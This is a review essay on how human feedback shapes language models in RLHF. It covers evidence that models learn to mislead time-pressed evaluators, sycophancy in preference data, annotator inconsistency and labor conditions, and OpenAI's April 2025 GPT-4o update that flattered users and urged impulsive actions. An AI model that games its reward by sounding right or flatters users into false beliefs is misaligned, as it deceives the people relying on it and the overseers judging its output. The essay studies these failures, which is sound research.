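Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training software cut the prompt to 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left. The reward model received none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The model had no way of learning which answers were right, so training could only reward it for sounding right.

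They then reran the reading task with the general reward model, a newer Llama model, full passages and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy as it had in the original experiment. In their summary, they attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but this rerun suggests that the newer model or the new instructions mattered too. They didn't rerun the other two settings or ask people to judge the new model's answers.

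Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long article, and that training software commonly cuts off long texts. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices.

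The critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training produces a misleading model. It does much less to weaken the findings about the evaluators, who had the passage in front of them and still approved most of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right. The programming result is harder to assess because the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may be why the programs became dense. That result also rests on only 10 evaluators and was barely statistically significant. Neither side disputes that training for people's approval gives a model some incentive to mislead them.

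In a further test, Wen and colleagues replaced the flawed rewards with one given only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than before. Developers can do this only where they can check answers automatically.

### Confident wording

A year earlier, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many mistakes annotators find. They told several models to answer in either an authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the replies. For comparison, the researchers carefully checked 300 replies for each type of error themselves.

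Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive replies and narrower for cautious ones. Crowdworkers found more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious replies tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers admit that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased, and they knew what they were testing for.

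Asking annotators for a single overall score hides such errors further. In another part of the study, one group marked ten kinds of error and a different group rated the same replies from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Asking directly about facts didn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers included replies to a different question, annotators marked those as less factual, although they had been instructed to judge facts independently of the question. It seems that annotators formed a general impression of a reply, which influenced their other ratings.

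Hosking and colleagues also offered preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive than their quality justifies. At the same quality rating, Meta's Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which had not been trained with RLHF. The models differed in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. Judging by the reward-model scores that Zhou and colleagues reported a year later, training mainly penalizes expressions of doubt rather than rewarding expressions of confidence, but users still interpret the remaining plain statements as confident.

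### A taste for agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the source of sycophancy in the company's own preference data. They used 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that crowdworkers had produced for Bai and colleagues. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using these descriptions correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 71.3% of comparisons it hadn't seen, about as often as a large preference model trained on the same data.

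Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a win, though not always the best one. Truthfulness also helped. No feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. By the reward formula in the first section, a 56% chance of winning is worth 0.24 points of reward, and an assistant could gain this much every time a user voices an opinion. Whether it learns to do so depends on what else the reward model favors. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two kinds of sycophancy fell. Some kinds rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so the preference data can't be the only cause.

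"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested responses to 266 misconceptions. The preference model chose a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's mistake, and someone who held the belief might well have done worse.

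*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines when annotators prefer replies that agree with the user. Annotators have good reason to prefer agreement when the user's statement is true, the paper points out. The researchers, at Meta, used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate how far each reply agreed with it. The model's verdicts on whether agreement was appropriate matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test cases. The team applied this grader to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

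| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both replies agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between "more" and "less" | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap when the user's factual claim was valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

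Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators like flattery and models learn it from them. Their conclusion seems right for HH-RLHF, where agreeing with the user helped a reply more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral question.

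Chatbot Arena's result is harder to dismiss because its largest gap, 23.4 points, is for invalid claims about morals and relationships, where agreement does the most harm. It is also the only one of the three datasets where ordinary users vote on replies to their own messages. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked only to imagine that they had written the request. Like Arena's voters, Cheng and colleagues' participants favored agreement, in their case from an assistant that took their side in their own conflicts. The datasets also differ in topics and instructions, so voting on replies to one's own messages is only one possible reason for the gap.

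Agreement with users can cause problems in training even when it is justified. If most users' claims are valid, a reward model may learn to favor agreement in general, including agreement with invalid claims.

### Whether disagreement is error or a difference of opinion

OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They may have shared the same preferences and each picked the wrong reply by mistake 16% of the time, or they may have made no mistakes and wanted different things. A developer should average away mistakes, but averaging real differences in preference gives an assistant that suits the majority and ignores everyone else. Asking the same people to judge the same replies again would distinguish the two explanations. They would match their own earlier choices only 73% of the time if they all shared the same preferences, and every time if they made no mistakes.

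Some disagreement between annotators must be error, because some questions have a right answer. In Wen and colleagues' study, the confidence ratings that pairs of evaluators gave the same programs correlated at only 0.63, although each program either worked or didn't. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, and found 0.94 for whether a reply refused a request and 0.64 for whether it contained factual errors, which take more effort to identify.

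Annotators' judgments can also differ because their values do. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries what they wanted from AI, then had them talk to 21 language models and score the replies. Most preference data comes with little or no information about who gave it, but PRISM links every score to a profile of the participant, including age, religion, education and a description of their values in their own words. It also includes samples that match the UK and US populations on age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to have conversations about values or controversial subjects as well as ordinary ones, and gave them no guidelines on what makes a good reply.

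Nearly all participants agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed more about whether an AI should reflect their own values, which averaged 54, with scores spread widely above and below that. Participants' backgrounds had some influence on the subjects they raised, though every subject attracted a mix of people. The preferences participants stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing between models, so a developer could get different results from asking people for principles than from asking them for ratings.

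PRISM is broader than earlier datasets, but its participants still skew white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English. The replies were limited to about 50 words, which left little room for the long, persuasive arguments that misled Wen's readers.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

PRISM participants sometimes scored the same reply more than once, so researchers can check whether their scores were consistent. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used these repeats to argue that many annotations don't record a preference. The paper draws on research into opinion surveys, including a 1964 study in which Converse asked people the same political questions at different times and found that their answers were only weakly related. Many people had no settled opinion but answered anyway. Others do think about the question but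 form a view on the spot, based on what happens to be on their mind.

PRISM participants scored 683 pairs of near-identical prompts, with the same person scoring both prompts in a pair. In 136 pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The same was true of 240 of 673 pairs (36%) in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. The median PRISM annotator was reportedly inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. The 20% and 56% figures can both be right only if the more consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs, and the claim that a typical annotator is routinely inconsistent depends on the 56% figure.

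In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as reflecting no real preference and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. In one of the 14, a participant scored a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

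Some of these cases may reflect PRISM's design rather than unreliable judgment. Participants scored up to four replies side by side, so a greeting could deserve 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to three better ones. Scores can also drift without affecting training, because reward models learn from the differences between scores for replies to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider adds noise and that its scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

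PluriHarms suggests that a prompt's wording can affect how harmful an annotator judges it to be. On pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the repeated ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave zero to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. However, there were only three such pairs, and someone who knows little about reactors could easily take the second request for an ordinary engineering question.

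This inconsistency affects the labels that developers would train on. More consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful than less consistent ones did, by an average of 13 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment switched between harmful and not harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as a sign that averaging won't remove the errors, because the errors lean in one direction.

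That conclusion assumes that consistent annotators are better ones. Someone who rates nearly every prompt as extremely harmful will rarely be inconsistent, so the filter may have kept strict annotators rather than careful ones. Removing a group of annotators at random would also flip some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model, and nobody should adopt the filter until someone has tested that. Still, the choice of annotators changes the safety label on nearly one prompt in five, so a developer needs a reason for that choice.

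The study also reports that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain it. Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by recruiting a different kind of person.

### Ways to get better judgments

The usual remedy is to ask several annotators and take the majority answer. This works well if most of them are likely to be right. If five annotators make mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time when each is right 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. On the same assumptions, five of the readers who misjudged 58.5% of answers in Wen's experiment would misjudge about 66% by majority vote.

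Annotators' mistakes aren't independent. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, notes that annotators who agree may all be mistaken, because they share a bias or because unclear instructions led them to judge something slightly different from what was intended. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless list asking more people as a possible remedy for sycophancy. This should help with easy misconceptions, which most people recognize, and least with hard ones.

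Hosking and colleagues recommend a selected pool of trained and well-motivated annotators. Wen's evaluators nearly fit that description, with relevant experience, a round of training and bonuses for accuracy, but they were still misled. They lacked time, whereas the groups of three to five people who produced the correct answers in the reading task read the passages with no time limit. People can therefore judge such questions well when they have as long as they need. Wen and colleagues varied neither the time limit nor the evaluators' ability, so they can't say how much more time or greater ability would help. Reading every source in full would also make each judgment far more expensive.

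Models can also help annotators find errors by critiquing a reply or by debating opposite answers. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that a two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. McAleese and colleagues reported that model-written critiques helped catch bugs in code. Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work didn't test the aids on subtle, misleading errors, though a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues did. A critic model can also write confident text that is wrong, and participants in Bowman and colleagues' study sometimes believed such text.

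Some checks need no judgment. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, a program marked whether each quotation in the model's argument appeared word for word in the story. This would expose invented quotations, but not real ones taken out of context. They changed several things at once in the rerun, so their results don't show how much this check contributed.

Finally, a developer can write down principles and have a model apply them, as Anthropic did for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. Sharma and colleagues tried a simple version of this by adding an explicit request for truthful answers to the input of Claude 2's preference model. Picking the highest-scoring replies then gave less sycophantic results than with the ordinary preference model, but still fell well short of an ideal judge that always prefers the truth.

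Principles that sound harmless can make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that might lead an automated judge to reward sycophancy and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had the judge grade replies by instructions that emphasized these values, then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the grades. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played the same values down. Emphasizing randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. The 2.95-point effect is modest and comes from a single model and values picked to produce it, but it arose without any human votes.

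People also have to choose the principles. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants to write their own instructions for an AI, and common themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. A developer could write a rule about factuality that nearly all the participants would accept. But they would want different rules on contested moral questions, and a written principle would settle those questions in favor of whoever wrote it.

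## The working conditions of annotators

Annotators often work for a vendor rather than the company whose model they judge, and the vendor's quotas, pay and training may affect both the workers and their labels. Perrigo's (2023) investigation for Time magazine, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, traced one such arrangement from the developer's contracts to the workers' payslips.

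### Labeling text for a safety filter

From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya. About three dozen of its workers there read and labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech.

Sama's workers produced examples used to train a separate program to detect toxic text. OpenAI built this detector into ChatGPT to catch harmful replies before users saw them, and said that the work also helped it remove toxic text from training data. People often confuse this work with RLHF, but ranking replies for RLHF was a different job, which OpenAI gave to about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Nothing in Perrigo's account suggests that Sama's workers did any ranking.

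Perrigo interviewed four of the workers, who spoke anonymously, and reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents. Sama disputed several of his findings.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful, and only in groups for two of the workers | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

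The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on the quota, because Perrigo saw payslips, whereas three workers contradict the company about the quota. The quota matters for label quality as well as for the workers. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A quota of 250 leaves about two minutes per passage, half the time most people need to read 1,000 words, while a quota of 70 leaves almost eight minutes.

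OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. The most junior labelers took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, presumably before tax.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said this was because OpenAI had asked for illegal images in a separate project, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. Workers said their managers had also blamed bad publicity about Sama's work for Facebook. Workers had told managers that the project "was a way to provide for our families", but most of the labelers moved to lower-paid work without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit material, and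 others lost their jobs.

### Vendors, platforms and pay

OpenAI told Time that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. If the workers' accounts are right, OpenAI didn't know the conditions under which its contracted work was done.

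Anthropic has also left the management of annotators to other companies. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviews what developers have disclosed about their annotators. For the 2022 work by Bai and colleagues, Anthropic hired US workers through the crowdwork sites MTurk and Upwork, and reported their ages, ethnicity and education. For Claude 3, it said it works with "several data work platforms" responsible for engaging and managing the workers. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers use sites such as Appen and Clickworker as independent "work providers", without an employer.

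Researchers who hire annotators themselves tend to report better pay. *InterMT* (2025), a preference dataset from Peking University, used 30 full-time annotators on a standard 40-hour week. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of annotation assisted by language models, recruited people in the US and UK through the research participant site Prolific.

| Work | Hourly pay | Compared with a local minimum wage | Who reported it |
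|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling toxic text, Kenya | $1.32 to $2 after tax | 0.9 to 1.3 times | Perrigo |
| Preference data, China | $8.56 to $10.23 | 2.3 to 2.8 times | The researchers, in *InterMT* |
| Labeling quotations, US and UK | $12 | 1.6 times | The researchers, in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* |

The researchers in China and those using Prolific set the pay rate themselves, so they knew what workers earned, but they also had a reason to describe it as fair. A developer that pays a vendor by the hour may know only what it pays the vendor, not what the workers earn.

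Some disputes have reached the courts. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, Perrigo's earlier reporting on Facebook moderators in Kenya led to a lawsuit against Facebook and a successful vote to unionize. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites a December 2024 SFGate report on a lawsuit accusing Scale AI, a large vendor, of widespread wage theft. This allegation is closer to RLHF than the Kenyan case because Scale AI supplies preference data.

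*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews interviews and surveys with practitioners and reports that several teams have revised annotators' pay, offered mental health resources or opened channels between annotators and engineers. Such a channel might have helped one of Sama's labelers, who asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if the victim later appeared to reciprocate. The document Perrigo saw contained no answer.

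### Red-teaming as labor

Besides reading disturbing text, red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful replies, often play the part of someone who wants it, such as a white supremacist looking for propaganda. They then record what the model produced and start again. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this work "interactional labor" and argue that it carries its own risks to mental health. They cite interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

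Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual reality version of Milgram's obedience study, by Slater and others, to explain why conversations with a machine might harm red-teamers. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker when the learner communicated only by text, as in much red-teaming. The experiment measured stress during a single session, so it can't show whether months of such work cause lasting harm.

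By contrast, Anthropic measured the well-being of its own red-teamers and found that they felt positive about the tasks. The findings may differ because a crowdworker who dislikes the task can pick another, while an employee may have to continue. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal for a research workshop, similarly argues that the hazards probably vary widely with the labor arrangement.

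In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 content moderators, data labelers and red-teamers and interviewed 22 for *AURA* (2024). The workers described shortcomings in their tools and performance metrics, poor workplace support and few ways to advance. Only nine of the 67 did any red-teaming. Because 78% were full-time employees, the survey provides little evidence about people who take tasks from a platform.

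How researchers reach workers also affects what they hear. Zhang and colleagues found participants partly through technology companies and vendors, which passed on the survey. The researchers promised anonymity and didn't record employers, so they can't compare one employer with another. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed Kenyan data workers through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective. Members of a collective may have more complaints than average, while workers who get a survey from their employer may have fewer or be less willing to voice them.

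For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-team AI systems or work closely with those who do. Most of the interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support. One worker said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health." *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests measures such as content warnings, breaks and the right to opt out, which would cost little compared with most of what a developer spends on a model.

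These interviews also contain the most direct evidence that working conditions can change what a developer learns. Red-teaming often began only after the software was built, when a serious finding could delay its release. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. In another, the red team switched off the sensors that fed a weather-forecasting system. Leaders ordered them to stop, although the defenders could not repair the flaw. Stopping a test this way could make its record look reassuring.

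Narrow instructions can also hide problems. One expert wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. A member of a four-person team at a social media company said the team discussed only its assigned keywords. Tests like these can't reveal a harmful reply that contains none of the listed words. An engineer at an e-commerce platform said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety because regulators were unlikely to single it out. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and referrals, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Their accounts show that such pressure occurs but not how common it is.

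### Instructions, quality checks and language models

Preference data also reflect what workers are told to value. NVIDIA's dataset of 40,476 comparisons, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), shows how much labels depend on the way they are collected. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. For each pair of replies, three to five annotators chose one of six scores, from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or said that neither was valid. They justified the score in a sentence or two.

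The guidelines told annotators to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established styles, and to penalize replies in the wrong language. An annotator who dislikes comments should therefore mark down the uncommented code they would rather receive. This is reasonable if the developer wants to teach a house style, but the resulting data doesn't measure what users like. PRISM's participants, by contrast, had no guidelines to follow. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a finding by Parmar and others that dataset creators' instructions may also influence annotators in ways that make a model look better in tests than it is.

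Quality checks then removed some of the remaining disagreement. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed most. If five annotators gave 2, 2, 3, −1 and −2, the published preference would come from the first three. They dropped comparisons where even those three were far apart. They acknowledge that this filter partly explains the resulting agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The filter removes careless answers, but also those of a minority with a real difference of opinion.

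The choice of vendor may matter too. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm judgments, with scores clustering near −2 and 2, while scores from Translated's annotators clustered near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its workers, explicitly or not, to take clear positions. Alternatively, Translated's multilingual prompts may have been easier and so produced replies of similar quality, since they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. But the programming prompts also came from ShareGPT, and Scale AI's annotators judged those firmly. This favors the vendor explanation but doesn't prove it, because faults in code may be easier to see. The researchers didn't train their reward models on comparisons with an average score of 0, so if a vendor encourages caution, more of its workers' judgments will be thrown away.

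Workers can also ask a language model to do the judging. Wang and colleagues let annotators check facts on the internet but prohibited language-model tools. The ban shows that they considered this a risk, but it doesn't show how many people broke it. A worker paid for speed has a reason to paste two replies into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The developer would then receive a model's opinion instead of the human feedback it paid for. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 prefers its own replies and those of models trained to answer as it does, so the copied verdicts could carry that bias into the reward model.

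Employers sometimes welcome the practice. One of Ren's interviewees needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model and found little of it online, so he had ChatGPT rewrite single items into many versions. The rest of the red team adopted his method. This gave a small team more material, but variants of one false story test a model less broadly than the same number of different stories. Eleven of the 15 red-teamers had high expectations of automated testing tools but didn't rely on the ones available, because they found them inaccurate or unsuited to the job.

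### Whether strain changes what annotators prefer

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer replies that comfort and validate the user immediately and unconditionally. Their paper describes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no results.

Suppose that annotators prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$ with probability $p_0$ when they are not under strain, and that strain changes this by $\delta$. If a fraction $f$ of all judgments come from annotators under strain, the average preference in the data is

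$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of judgments come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a reply, a reply that would have won half the time wins 53% of the time. That gives it a 0.12-point advantage in the reward formula, half the advantage that matching a user's beliefs could have in Anthropic's data. As with other shared biases, adding annotators won't remove this shift. Annotators who share a vendor and a workload may also make correlated judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure, but not larger.

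Training can then amplify the advantage. In the ideal case, the odds that the assistant gives reply $a$ rather than reply $b$ rise by a factor of $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. The odds rise by 13% with $\lambda = 1$ and more than triple with $\lambda = 0.1$. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured $f$ or $\delta$ for RLHF annotators.

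Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways in which annotators' strain could affect preference data. Workers might move between safety labeling and ranking at the same vendor and carry their distress with them, or the ranking itself might involve prompts about abuse or suicide. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and they say direct evidence about ranking is limited. Public sources rarely show whether the same people do both jobs.

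The predicted direction is also uncertain. Annotators worn down by distressing material might value comfort more, as the hypothesis assumes, but they might equally become numb or impatient and choose the shorter reply. Wang and colleagues excluded unsafe prompts and replies from HelpSteer3, which should reduce annotators' exposure in that project but not the strain they bring from other projects.

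The proposed pilot study would look for unusually validating replies in three successive versions of the model Tülu 3, but it can't test whether annotators' strain caused them. GPT-4o rather than people supplied the new preference ratings for Tülu 3, so a positive result might only show that Tülu 3 had picked up GPT-4o's manner. A company might also make its assistant warm on purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge both limits and say that testing the cause requires either a controlled experiment or data on individual annotators, which developers hold. A developer could start, without adding stress, by randomizing the order of ordinary prompts and checking whether each annotator's choices change over a shift.

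### Unjust work and distorted data

Annotators' working conditions and the accuracy of their labels can vary independently. Perrigo's investigation gives evidence of low pay, lasting distress and, if the workers are right, heavy quotas. It contains almost nothing on whether the labels were correct, apart from the unanswered question about consent. Confident wrong answers misled even the experienced evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study. The contrast between Scale AI's and Translated's annotators likewise concerns the data and doesn't show that either vendor treated people badly. Ren's interviews are relevant to both working conditions and the quality of the work, since the pressure that isolated red-teamers also led managers to cut their tests short.

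Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hope that a link between strain and data quality would give developers an engineering reason, as well as an ethical one, to pay fairly and limit exposure. It might, but a company persuaded only by the engineering reason could also replace the workers with a model. Sama's labelers lost income when their employer stopped exposing them to harmful text, and automation could do the same on a larger scale. Automation would not spare everyone the exposure either. One of Ren's interviewees explained that red-teamers label harmful content mainly to train the tools meant to do the labeling for them.

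## What records of deployed assistants show

Users rate an assistant's replies by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and companies keep many of these ratings together with the conversations. The users are judging replies to their own problems, whereas paid annotators mostly judge replies to strangers. But a click only records whether someone liked a reply, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model within days of releasing it, even though people had liked it in testing.

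### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explained what happened in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described the training and testing in more detail.

OpenAI had already released several major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. For each update, it tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. Part of the training is reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects the finished model.

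The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

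Giving more weight to users' clicks can make training favor flattery, even if the primary signal stays the same. As an invented example, suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on clicks, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If clicks have a weight of 0.3, the honest reply has the higher total, 1.06 to 0.97. If their weight rises to 0.5, the flattering reply has the higher total, 1.15 to 1.10.

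| Check | What OpenAI saw | What the check could not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed datasets | Generally good results | Sycophancy, because no launch test measured it |
| Safety tests | Good enough to proceed | Most harm from agreeing with a well-meaning user, because the tests focused on malicious ones |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Whether the replies they liked were good for them |
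| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | How often the problem would occur |
| Use by the public | Clear sycophancy within two days | Which change in training had caused it |

The trial with users before launch couldn't warn of a problem with using thumbs-up clicks as a measure, though it seems the most persuasive of the checks because real users tried the new model. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. It had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up clicks, so a good result on that measure was close to guaranteed.

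Only the expert testers noticed anything wrong before launch, and they didn't identify it as sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

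OpenAI said it would now let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the trial with users looks good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and offer users a choice of default personalities.

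Some of these changes address the failure better than others. Feedback from early volunteers would add more first impressions unless OpenAI asked them about something other than whether they liked the model. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click, but people can stay satisfied with an assistant that always takes their side. A test for sycophancy fills the most obvious gap, since OpenAI did not run one before launch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy.

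Neither post gives the weight of the new signal, the size of the trial or its results. Outsiders therefore cannot verify OpenAI's explanation, though it is plausible and reflects badly on the company.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT, in logs and in a trial

A few weeks before that update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of users' emotional well-being, which clicks don't measure. One relied mainly on logs and the other was a randomized trial.

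Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, looked for signs of emotional use in more than 3 million conversations without having anyone read them. A language model answered up to 25 questions about each conversation, starting with five broad ones, such as whether the user seemed lonely. If it answered yes to one of those, it went on to related specific questions, such as whether the assistant had called the user "honey".

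The study focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to it aloud. Heavy users were those who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on some day. About 6,000 of them had most of their conversations in English. Most of them rarely or never showed a given sign, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this top tenth.

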